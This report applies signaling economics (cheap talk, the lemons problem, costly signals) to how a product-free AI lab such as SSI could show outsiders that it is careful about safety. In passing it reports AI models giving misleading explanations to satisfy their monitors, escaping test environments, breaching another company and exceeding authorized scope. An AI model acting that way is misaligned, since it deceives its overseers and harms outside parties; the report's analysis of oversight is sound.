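# How an AI lab could credibly signal that it is safe when outsiders cannot check

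## What exactly can outsiders not see?

Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded the American AI company Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*). SSI describes itself as a "straight-shot" lab, which means it plans to make a safe superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human intellect across a broad range of tasks, its first and only product. Until then it has nothing to sell. Outsiders have no system to test and very little to read, yet some of them must decide how far to believe that the company is careful.

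Economists call it asymmetric information when one party knows something that bears on a decision and the other cannot observe it. They have studied it in used-car markets, hiring and insurance, and asked how the informed party could make itself believed. The same question applies to any product-free lab, meaning an AI developer that trains advanced systems but sells and releases nothing.

### What SSI has made public

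Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has a standing public statement that fits on one short web page. The company promises to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead" and says its business model insulates safety from "short-term commercial pressures". It does not define "safety" or "ahead", name a test for either, or commit to any particular step if safety fell behind. Much of the rest of the page is a pitch to recruits.

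Most other details come from reporters. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, relaying a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, describes a company of about 20 people who were discouraged from naming their employer on LinkedIn. Job candidates had to put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks cellular and Wi-Fi signals, before entering the office. In July 2026 SSI still had no product and no published research, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia*. A month later, Globes's *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* counted over 50 employees and reported a rumor of a first model, but no report of a release had appeared by early December.

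Outsiders learn even about the company's finances second hand. SSI raised $1 billion in 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Nolan. In April 2025, Reuters reported a valuation of $32 billion, citing unnamed sources, in *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. By January 2026, SSI had raised a total of $3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal figure quoted in Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. In July, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment without disclosing the amount. A person briefed on the deal told Seetharaman of Reuters that it was $5 billion.

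Adding $3 billion and $5 billion gives $8 billion, which is also The Economist's total, as Singh relayed in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* in October 2026. Two Israeli outlets disagree. CTech wrote that SSI had raised around $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, while Globes wrote that it had raised $7 billion over two years. Neither account matches the individual rounds that other reporters traced, so $8 billion is the better number.

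SSI is the best-known "neolab", a term journalists and investors use for a startup that puts long-term AI research before products. According to Singh, The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 percent had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published code.

Wider definitions give larger counts. The venture capital firm Radical Ventures, in *the rise of the neolab*, counts more than 40 labs and $40 billion. Another investor, Leonis Capital, counts 119 labs and $94.3 billion since 2024, but it includes robotics and AI for science. Its report is cited in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese article on how investors price such companies. Some neolabs do have products, and few rely as heavily on calling themselves "safe" as SSI does. Still, a fair number of well-funded developers now operate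 without offering customers a product.

### Intentions, effort and the system itself

SSI's sentence about safety contains three claims. The first is that the company *plans* to keep safety ahead, which is about its intentions. The second is that it is *making sure* of this, which is about its work. The third is that safety *remains* ahead, which is about the AI system. Outsiders cannot observe any of the three, but for different reasons.

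Outsiders cannot see a lab's intentions, meaning what it would do in a situation that may not have arisen yet. Suppose the research succeeds, a rival is six months behind, and the safety tests come back ambiguous. In this report, a careful lab is one that would hold back a system it could not show to be safe, while a careless lab would go ahead. The people in charge presumably know which kind they run, though perhaps less surely than they think, and outsiders do not. Economists call this hidden information, because one side lacks a fact that already exists before the two sides deal with each other, such as the condition of a used car before a sale.

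A lab keeps choosing how much effort to put into safety after investors have paid and recruits have signed. In its public statement, SSI doesn't say how many of its 50-odd employees work on safety, or what share of its computing power will go to safety once Nvidia's chips arrive. Economists call choices that outsiders can't observe hidden action, and their standard example is the driver who takes less care once an insurer covers the damage.

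A lab with good intentions may still put too little effort into safety. Sutskever co-led a team at OpenAI that worked to keep very capable AI aligned with human values. Nolan reports that his co-lead, Jan Leike, left at about the same time and accused the company's leaders of letting safety processes take a "backseat to shiny products". This is one participant's account, but if it is right, safety efforts had slipped at a company that talked a good deal about safety, and the public heard this from Leike only after he had left.

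System safety, meaning whether the AI system itself would cause serious harm, may be hidden from the lab as well. Singh notes that testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that no significant ones remain. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that staff at the two labs have described internal models that gave misleading explanations to satisfy their human monitors. Even a lab with good intentions and a large safety team can therefore sincerely tell outsiders that its system is safe and be mistaken.

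### What outsiders learn from a release

Investors have funded long research without sales before, in biotechnology. A drug company moves through preclinical work, three phases of clinical trials and then approval, with defined endpoints and regulatory review, so outsiders can revise their opinion at each step. According to the Leonis report in 新浪科技, a neolab's long research cycle gives outsiders only scattered signs of progress. AI has no equivalent of the clinical trial. The closest checkpoint is a product release, after which evidence reaches outsiders by several routes.

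Outsiders can see the documentation a developer publishes. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) began his coverage in *AI #194* with its model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and test results. He found the model relatively vulnerable to some types of errors and put off a full report until people had spent more time with it. In *AI #190*, he called the safety report for Google's Gemini 4 Argon robust.

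Outsiders can also learn how a model behaves from its many users, who try things that no test team thought of and complain when they go wrong. Independent testers can buy access without an invitation from the lab, although government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute may want deeper access than a customer gets.

Outsiders also see reports of incidents and misuse. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* illustrates how much the public heard in one summer. Two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during testing. It later disclosed that it had disrupted an Iran-linked group using Claude to generate recommendations for targeting US naval forces.

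A lab with no product has no users, so it has no complaints or customer misuse to report. Independent testers get access only if the lab invites them. The lab could publish documentation, but it has no occasion to unless the law requires it. It can still have accidents like the breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, which happened during testing. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, according to IBTimes UK, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Outsiders would learn of such an accident only if the lab told them, an employee talked, or the victim traced the attack to the lab.

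Even when a company sells a product, outsiders cannot see everything it does. In September 2026, OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. The public knows this because OpenAI announced it, but cannot test the withheld model, just as it cannot test SSI's. Access to a product is not always enough either. Volkswagen sold its cars to anyone who wanted one and still deceived regulators about their emissions.

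### Who has to decide

Governments need evidence to decide whether to leave a lab alone, demand tests or step in. California cited the Hugging Face attack among its grounds when it sued OpenAI over its safeguards in late 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. A state attorney general who wondered about SSI would have only a web page and some press reports.

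Rival labs have to decide how fast to develop their own AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits on capability until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. He wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A lab deciding whether to commit will want to know whether the others are keeping to the limits, but outsiders can't measure the perplexity of a product-free lab's models because the lab doesn't release them.

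Recruits decide where to spend several years of work based on what the company chooses to show them at interview. Investors decide how much to pay for a share. They can bargain for a look inside, as Nvidia did, but they look for a chance of success, which is not the same as safety. Many appear to invest with less information. 新浪科技 describes investors who price neolabs by the founder's name, who agrees to join, and how eager other investors are. The public has the least access and carries much of the risk. Its decision is mostly political, namely how much regulation to support and whose assurances to accept.

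The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage makes the case for taking this problem seriously in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the US election of November 2024. He uses "benignness" to mean that a system or organization is not a significant danger to third parties. Under his demanding standard, outsiders should be highly confident that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident or through poor security, that its statements about risk and use are complete and accurate, and that it has no plan to do harm. If its plans changed, outsiders should be able to see signs of this early enough to act.

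Brundage argues that without such evidence, developers will cut corners on safety more often, because each fears that a less scrupulous competitor will overtake it. It is easier to be careful when you know that others are too. A small game shows how the argument works. The numbers are illustrative and give one lab's payoff for each combination of its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival takes care | Rival cuts corners |
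|---|---|---|
| Lab takes care | 3 | 0 |
| Lab cuts corners | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the lab's estimate of the probability that its rival takes care. Taking care is worth 3*p* on average, and cutting corners is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so taking care is better only if *p* is above one half. A lab that puts *p* at 0.4 expects 1.2 from taking care and 1.4 from cutting corners, so it cuts corners. Its rival reasons the same way and also cuts corners, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. If good evidence raised *p* to 0.8 for both labs, taking care would be worth 2.4 and cutting corners 1.8, and both would willingly take care.

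The argument fails if the winner of the race takes nearly everything, so that cutting corners against a careful rival brings 4 instead of 2. Cutting corners is then worth 1 + 3*p*, which beats 3*p* whatever the rival does, and proof of the rival's caution only confirms that a lab can get ahead by cutting corners. Brundage's argument therefore needs labs that would prefer shared caution if they could count on it. Pachocki's proposal suggests that some would, though a proposal is easy to make. Brundage does not offer credible signals as a complete solution. He acknowledges that the evidence may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property, and that some parties may refuse to limit their own options.

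### Senders, receivers and types

Economists who model such problems call the party with the hidden information the sender and the party who must decide without it the receiver. Here SSI is a sender, and governments, rivals, recruits, investors and the public are receivers. The sender's hidden characteristic is its type. Real labs vary in how careful they are, but two types, careful and careless, are enough to show the reasoning. A signal is anything the sender says or does that receivers can observe and draw conclusions from.

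Suppose, again only as an illustration, that there are ten labs without products, five careful and five careless. If all ten post the same promise, a receiver who reads one still faces even odds that the lab is careful. This is a pooling outcome, in which both types act alike and the act carries no information about type. If all five careful labs do something that no careless lab does, the outcome is separating, and a receiver who sees a lab do it can be sure that the lab is careful. In an intermediate case, four careful labs and one careless lab do it, so a lab that has done it is careful with a probability of four in five.

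Even an act that perfectly separated one type of lab from another would reveal only the lab's type. Outsiders would learn that the lab holds back systems it cannot show to be safe, but they still would not know how hard it was working on safety this month or whether the system in its data center was dangerous.

SSI's rules about phones and LinkedIn are probably a case of pooling. A careful lab has good reason to adopt them, since thieves who stole its work might cause the catastrophe it hopes to avoid, and a careless lab would want them to keep its ideas from competitors. Someone who hears about the Faraday cage therefore learns that SSI values its secrets, but learns little about how careful it is.

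## Why is a promise of safety worth so little by itself?

Safe Superintelligence promises to make sure its safety "always remains ahead". The promise cost nothing to publish, outsiders cannot check it, and the company has named no penalty for breaking it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be true and useful. For example, a stranger who gives you directions has no reason to mislead you, so you probably follow them. How much a listener can learn depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

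### How bias blurs a message

Crawford and Sobel (1982) turned this idea into a model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its simplest version, the sender knows a number, called the state, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver knows only the range. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action, which is also a number. The receiver wants the action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to be higher than the state by a fixed amount *b*, the bias, which both know. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and their own ideal action.

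Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the state is 0.5. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would report 0.6 to get the action he prefers. If she anticipated this and subtracted 0.1 from every report, he would report 0.7. She cannot trust exact reports, because he always wants to exaggerate by more than she corrects for.

Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the sender says only "low" or "high", and switches from one to the other at some state *t*. A receiver who hears "low" knows that the state is between 0 and *t*, so her best action is the midpoint, *t*/2. If she hears "high", her best action is (1 + *t*)/2. A sender whose state is exactly *t* must like the two actions equally, or he would switch somewhere else. His ideal action, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them:

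*t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + 1/4, which gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender with a state of 0.2 wants an action of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "low". He would still like to exaggerate slightly, but he can only do so by saying "high", and the receiver would then choose 0.65, which is more than he wants.

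*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) sets out the general case. Each interval has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it, so three messages fit only if *b* is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. When *b* reaches 1/4, the cutoff between "low" and "high" falls to zero, so the sender says "high" whatever he knows and the receiver learns nothing. The table compares the receiver's average loss with what it would be if nobody spoke.

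| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Cutoffs | Receiver's loss, compared with no talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | none needed | 0% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

At a bias of 0.1, two crude messages remove almost two thirds of the loss, so cheap talk can be worth quite a lot. But these are best cases, because there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender might as well talk at random (Dean 2017, *Cheap Talk*). In the laboratory experiments described in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, subjects revealed less as their interests diverged, as the model predicts, but still more than the model allows.

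### What a lab wants outsiders to believe

Here the state is how careful a lab is, and the action is how much outsiders trust it, for example how much freedom a regulator gives it. The bias is how much more trust the lab wants than its care deserves. A careful lab may have a small bias, because leaders who fear their own system may want someone to step in when they are getting it wrong. The bias is probably not zero, though, because they may think they judge risk better than officials do, or worry that an inspection would let a rival catch up.

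A careless lab wants as much trust as it can get, so describing its bias as fixed is too generous. If its true level of care is 0.2, it would like outsiders to act as if it were 1, a gap of 0.8. Every such lab would choose whichever message brought the most trust, so outsiders would have no reason to trust one message more than another. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are, and they all say they are good.

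In the model, an admission is more informative than a boast. At a bias of 0.1, "low" narrows the state to between 0 and 0.3, while "high" narrows it only to between 0.3 and 1. OpenAI made such an admission when it explained why it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, and this is easier to believe than an announcement that an AI model is safe. By contrast, because SSI's sentence includes the word "always", it is about the most flattering claim the company could make about its own safety. Even if a careful lab wrote that sentence honestly, a careless lab could easily copy it.

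*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that explicit commitments to behave ethically cannot work as signals on their own. To work, they would have to go together reliably with ethical behavior among the companies that make them. This is mostly right, but "cannot" is a little strong, because some careless labs would rather advertise their speed. Suppose that nine in ten careful labs call themselves safe, and six in ten careless ones do. An outsider who thought a lab equally likely to be careful or careless should then, on hearing the claim, put the chance that it is careful at 60 percent. That is some evidence, but not much for deciding whether to leave a lab alone with a superintelligence.

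### When careful labs drop out

Outsiders who cannot tell labs apart have to treat them all as average. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained how this hurts sellers of good products, using the example of used cars. The owner knows whether the car is a "lemon", American slang for a bad car, but the buyer does not.

In an example with invented numbers, three labs are worth 10, 6 and 2 to a funder who wants careful work, and they need 8, 5 and 1 to keep up their careful practices. Each is worth more than it needs, so a funder who could tell them apart would pay for all three, for a total gain of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. This funder can't tell them apart and offers each the average value, 6.

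The best lab needs 8 and drops out. The remaining two are worth 4 on average, so the funder lowers the offer to 4. The middle lab needs 5 and drops out too, leaving only the worst lab, which receives 2. Three quarters of the possible gain is lost, although nobody behaved irrationally. Talk would not have helped, because all three labs would have claimed to be the one worth 10.

The collapse depends on the numbers, since the first offer would have satisfied everyone if the best lab needed only 6. In Akerlof's own, harsher example, car quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. At any other price buyers might consider, the average car is also worth three quarters of what it costs. No cars are sold,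 even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the losses of people who get cheated and the honest business it drives away.

A real lab that could not pay for its careful practices might take the money and become less careful instead of closing, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

### Nobody is buying safety from SSI

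Akerlof's model predicts low offers if investors are paying for safety they cannot judge, but SSI received very high ones. JNS reports that SSI's valuation rose sixfold from one funding round to the next. James Cham, a venture capitalist whose firm has not invested in SSI, described the bet as "super-high risk" with a chance of backing someone who changes the world. According to Globes, some investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. This suggests that investors are paying for capability, which a careless lab can sell just as well, so SSI's $8 billion is not evidence that anyone has judged it careful.

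Car buyers have good reason to pay more for a better car because they are stuck with a bad one. But the people who would benefit most from a safe superintelligence are mostly not party to any deal with SSI, and a lab that sells nothing has no customers who might pay extra for a safer product.

The lemons problem can arise even when people give a lab something other than money. Recruits may accept lower pay to work somewhere careful, regulators may apply lighter rules, and rivals may slow down. If they all treat each lab as average, they give careful labs too little and careless labs too much. Akerlof noted that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers. A lab without products that spent an extra year on safety would slightly improve the reputation of such labs in general but do little for its own.

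His argument also depends on the seller knowing more than the buyer. When both have the same estimate of each car's quality, the market works. The lemons model therefore fits a lab's intentions and effort better than the safety of its systems, because the lab may be nearly as uncertain about that safety as everyone else.

### Publishing results instead of promises

A lab might try to do better by publishing the results of its own safety reviews. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2024) studies whether publishing results would help when outsiders can see how many items passed and failed, but not how the party reporting them decided which.

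In their example, a dealer has 30 good cars in every 100. The price is fixed, and buyers will buy only if a car is at least as likely to be good as bad. If the dealer could commit to a grading policy, he would pass all 30 good cars and 30 bad ones. Half the passed cars would then be good, which is just enough for buyers to accept them. But the dealer gets 2 from any sale, while an unsold good car is worth 1 to him and an unsold bad one is worth nothing. He can raise his total from 120 to 150 by secretly passing 60 bad cars and keeping all the good ones, while still reporting 60 passes. Buyers expect him to do this, so they ignore the grades and buy nothing.

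The same holds when the market sets the price. Lin and Liu show that in a lemons market no credible disclosure earns the seller more than saying nothing, although a seller who could commit would reveal everything.

Suppose an AI lab announces that it reviewed 100 risky experiments last year and stopped 40 of them. If the most dangerous experiments were also the ones it most wanted to run, it could have approved those and stopped 40 it cared less about, and the total would look just as responsible.

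Grades are believable when swapping them would hurt the sender. In another of Lin and Liu's examples, a school gains more from placing a strong student than a weak one, so it doesn't want to pass the weak and fail the strong. A lab that really wanted to stop its most dangerous experiments would be in the same position. But outsiders couldn't believe its totals until they knew it was this kind of lab, which is what they were trying to find out.

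Grades are also believable if the sender cares only about how many items pass, not which ones. But outsiders need many verdicts before they can check the totals. SSI has published no totals, and it plans only one product, so a verdict of "safe" would give outsiders no pattern to check.

### When talk is worth more

People who share a goal can believe what they tell each other. Dean mentions a bomb disposal squad, and works through the example of a hunt that succeeds only if every villager joins in. Each villager knows privately how much of a burden hunting would be for him. If the villagers don't talk, nobody hunts, because each doubts that the others will. If they first announce "yes" or "no", and hunt only when everyone has said "yes", the announcements are believable, because a villager who plans to stay at home gains nothing by sending the others out.

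AI labs that promise each other they will be careful are not quite in this position. In the game between two labs described earlier, a lab that cuts corners gets 2 if its rival takes care and 1 if the rival also cuts corners. A lab that has decided to cut corners would therefore still want its rival to be careful, and would make the same promise as an honest lab. SSI's sentence could reassure rivals only if a careless SSI had nothing to gain from their caution.

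Speaking to several audiences at once can keep a speaker honest if the audiences want to hear different things. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, 1989) showed that a public statement can be believable even if neither audience would believe it in private. Suppose a lab says that it will go slowly. Any lab that says this gains 3 from lighter treatment by regulators, but investors give it less money. A careful lab loses 2 from this, and a careless lab loses 5 because it wanted the money to race. Both labs would make the promise to regulators alone, and neither would make it to investors alone. In public, the careful lab gains 1 overall and the careless lab loses 2, so only the careful lab makes the promise.

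An additional audience can also make talk less informative, as Farrell and Gibbons recognized. Newer models show both effects. In *Who Says What* (2026), a third listener can allow more precise messages than in Crawford and Sobel's model. But in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), witnesses increase the speaker's effective bias. Under the formula in one of its examples, a witness would raise a bias of 0.22 to about 0.27, a level at which talk conveys nothing.

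SSI's statement is public, but it contains nothing that investors or regulators would dislike. Investors read that the company will "advance capabilities as fast as possible", and regulators read that safety will stay ahead. A careless lab would therefore lose nothing by copying it. A promise to accept a year's delay if a particular test failed would be more informative, because investors would read it too and would dislike the delay.

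Some people also dislike lying, even when they could get away with it, and Eilat and Neeman (2023) cite a large experimental literature documenting this. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) adds this dislike to the cheap-talk model. Senders still exaggerate, but receivers can often work out by how much and correct for it. The correction fails near the top of the scale, where many different senders all make the highest claim available.

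A simple model shows how large the penalty for lying must be for a promise of safety to be informative. In it, half of all labs are careful, and a lab gains 3 if outsiders are certain that it is careful and proportionally less if they are less sure. All careful labs promise safety, and a careless lab that does so loses 2 to a bad conscience. If no careless lab lied, the promise would be worth 3 and some would start lying. If they all lied, it would be worth 1.5 and some would stop. In equilibrium, half of them lie. A lab that makes the promise is then careful with a probability of two thirds, so the promise is worth 2, which equals the penalty for lying. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, every careless lab lies and outsiders learn nothing from the promise. If it is 3 or more, none lies. Results like this depend on the details of the model. In *Truth and Deception* (2026), one equilibrium becomes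 fully informative even though the penalty for lying is small.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to SSI. Its founders may well feel bound by what they wrote, but people who later take over decisions may feel less bound because they did not write it. Eilat and Neeman observe that a statement cannot deceive a listener who doesn't believe it. If everyone reads mission statements as advertising, the people who write them have less reason to feel guilty about exaggerating. Vague wording also reduces guilt, because the writer can usually find some reading on which the sentence is true.

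### Could anyone tell if SSI broke its promise?

In Best and Quigley's *Persuasion for the long run*, a public record of a sender's past accuracy can be enough to make its talk credible, even when the sender has no other reason to be accurate. A defender of SSI could therefore argue that even a vague promise gives people something to hold against the company later. But this works only if someone can compare what the company said with what happened. A few imaginary events can test whether SSI's sentence allows that comparison.

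| Event | Would it break the promise about safety? |
|---|---|
| SSI halves its safety staff | No. SSI has promised no level of staffing. |
| SSI trains a stronger model before it has finished testing the last one | Unclear. SSI has not defined "ahead", and outsiders would not know. |
| A model escapes its test environment and attacks another company | Unclear. SSI could say that it caught the problem in time. |
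| SSI announces that it now puts speed before safety | Yes. |
| SSI's system causes a catastrophe | Very probably, but too late to help. |

The wording explains most of these answers. "We plan to" describes an intention, and a plan can change later without having been false when it was stated. Safety and capability have no common unit, so it isn't clear what it would mean for one to be ahead of the other. "Always" is the only strict word in the sentence, and it applies to something that nobody outside the lab can measure. The law punishes some false statements, but it is also hard to apply to a statement this indefinite.

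Even a serious accident might not show that SSI had been dishonest. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that reports how confident it is and a user who decides whether to rely on it. The model has no equilibrium in which the agent is fully honest and its reports matter. If the user believed the agent to be honest, she would put a failure down to an honest mistake, so the agent could exaggerate without losing her trust. A lab is in much the same position, because even a careful lab can be wrong about its own system.

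SSI could make a promise that outsiders could catch it breaking. For instance, it could promise to publish an outside tester's report every six months, starting on a stated date. When first published, this promise would still prove little, because a lab could make it without intending to keep it. AI developers have also revised their safety commitments before, but anyone could notice if a report was missing.

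The existing promise may count for more inside the company. Employees can see how SSI divides its computing power and what happens when a test goes badly, so they can give "ahead" a meaning that outsiders can't. Someone who joined because of the promise could resign over it and publicly explain why, much as Jan Leike did at OpenAI.

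## What makes a signal expensive to fake?

All job applicants say they are good, but only some have a degree. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained why employers might pay graduates more even if college had taught them nothing useful. A degree takes less effort for an able student than for a weak one. If the difference is large enough, able students find a degree worth the effort and weak ones don't, so employers can tell them apart.

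The same reasoning applies to labs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab gains 10 if outsiders believe it is careful and nothing if they believe it is careless. It can signal by delaying its next training run, and outsiders can see how long it waits. A careful lab loses 1 for each month of delay, because it would have spent most of that time on safety tests anyway. A careless lab has no use for the time and loses 3 a month. Outsiders trust any lab that waits at least *s* months and no others.

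The careful lab will wait if 10 − *s* is above zero, which means *s* is below 10. The careless lab will refuse if 10 − 3*s* is below zero, which means *s* is above 10/3. So if the required wait is between 10/3 and 10 months, only the careful lab will accept it. At four months, for example, the careful lab gains 6, while a careless lab that copied it would lose 2. At two months the careless lab would also gain by waiting, so outsiders would soon have no reason to trust labs that waited.

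Now suppose that a month costs both labs the same amount, *c*. The careful lab waits only if *s* is below 10/*c*, and the careless lab refuses only if *s* is above 10/*c*. No delay meets both conditions, so delay cannot separate the labs, however expensive it is. Spence's result therefore needs the single-crossing condition, which requires an extra unit of the signal to cost the careless type more than the careful type.

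What a lab gains from being believed also matters. If a careless lab gained 30, perhaps because lighter regulation would let it race, it would accept a delay of up to 10 months. The careful lab would wait no longer than that, so the range of delays that separated them would disappear. The test for any signal is therefore whether a careless lab would lose more than a careful one by sending it, after counting what the careless lab would gain from being believed.

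Even a signal that passes the test can be wasteful. If eight in ten labs are careful and nobody signals, outsiders' trust is worth 8 to every lab. A careful lab that waits just long enough to distinguish itself from careless ones keeps only about 6.7.

### Four ways to pay

The political scientist James Fearon brought these ideas into the study of war and diplomacy in 1997, describing two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs, by spending money it won't get back, or tie its hands, by raising the penalty for backing down later. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) traces both kinds to Spence and adds two more, classifying signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether its size depends on what the sender does next. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).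 The examples in the table are CSET's.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing to account for the use of AI chips in data centers |
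| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investment in AI models whose workings people can understand |

Tying hands fits the test best, because only labs that break their word lose anything. But someone has to notice the broken promise and impose the penalty. A lab that publicly commits to testing its models risks little more than its reputation, unless it has also agreed to forfeit something if it doesn't test them.

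Sunk costs work less well as a signal for labs than for governments. A testing facility costs the same whether a careful or a careless lab builds it. Between countries, wasting money can still be informative, because a country determined to fight for a territory usually values it more than a bluffing country does. But a careless lab wants to be trusted at least as much as a careful one does, so it would be at least as willing to pay for the facility.

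If only the careful lab plans to use the facility, part of the cost becomes reducible. Suppose both labs spend 3 on tools for understanding their models. The careful lab later saves 2 on safety work it would have done anyway, so its net cost is 1. The careless lab doesn't use the tools, so its net cost is 3. These are the same costs as for a month of delay in the earlier example. In practice the gap would be narrower, because such tools also help a careless lab find out why its product isn't working.

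A sender may stop incurring installment costs. Quek distinguishes costs that a sender cannot escape from those it could later abandon, which need some other mechanism to commit the sender to continuing. For example, a lab could account for its chips for two years and stop just before the training run that mattered most.

### Do people believe costly signals?

Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017, in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek varied how much the threat cost X, on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly), and asked how likely X was to carry it out. The table shows the average answers on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

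| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

In every experiment, people found the most expensive threat more believable than the free one, although for installment costs the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.147). A cost of 2 helped only when X could recover it by carrying out the threat. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might do no good because it shows the sender was unwilling to send a bigger one. In the example with the labs, a two-month delay is such a signal.

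It is risky to conclude from the table that one mechanism works better than another. People rated a free threat at 4.45 in the experiment on tying hands and at 3.11 in the one on reducible costs, so their ratings probably depended on the wording as well as the cost. They were also judging threats, and a regulator judging a promise of restraint may think differently.

An earlier experiment by Quek was less encouraging. Participants played a game in which some had more reason than others to stand firm. Those with more reason were more likely to pay a sunk cost to signal it, as the theory predicts, but their opponents gave way just as often without the signal as with it.

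### Why it is harder to look harmless than determined

A lab that wants to look careful has a harder task than a government that wants to look tough. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares signals of peaceful intent with signals of resolve, meaning willingness to fight. A leader who threatens war in public and then backs down looks weak, and voters may punish her. A leader who really means to fight won't back down, so she can make the strongest threat available without that risk. A bluffer then has to match the threat or reveal that she is bluffing.

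Signals of peaceful intent are usually risky to send, even for a sincere government. A country that cuts its army to reassure one neighbor becomes more vulnerable to the others. It takes similar risks if it passes up easy expansion or accepts an arms treaty that favors the other side. Tying hands is also less reliable for these signals, because voters may not mind if their leader breaks a promise to a rival country. Honest governments therefore hesitate to send strong signals of peace, and a hostile government can easily copy the weak ones they do send.

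Suppose that each month of delay also sets any lab back by an extra 4 against its rivals. The monthly loss then rises from 1 to 5 for a careful lab and from 3 to 7 for a careless one, and a delay separates the two only if it lasts between 10/7 and 2 months. The careful lab can keep at most about 2.9 of the 10 it gains from being believed, down from 6.7.

A careful lab may also mind losing ground more than a careless one does, because it fears what a careless rival would build. If only the careful lab bears the extra 4, it loses 5 from a month's delay while the careless lab loses 3, so outsiders can't tell the two apart by how long they delay. A lab that refuses to slow down is therefore not necessarily careless.

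Yoder points out that good behavior by a rising power is weak evidence of its intentions, since it has strong reason to behave well while others can still stop it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an extreme form of this problem: how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that seems large today might be trivial compared with what an aggressive country could gain once it had such AI, so that country could pretend to be restrained until then.

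A careless lab that expects to build the first superintelligence is in a similar position. Being believed may be worth far more to it than 30, the value at which the separating range disappeared in the example above.

Patell and Guest also warn that intentions can change as power comes within reach, or when new people take charge. They think costly signals that change what a country will later want to do are more promising, though harder to arrange, than those that only reveal what it wants now. But they are more hopeful if other countries doubt that such AI is possible, because modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack.

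### Anthropic's delay of Claude

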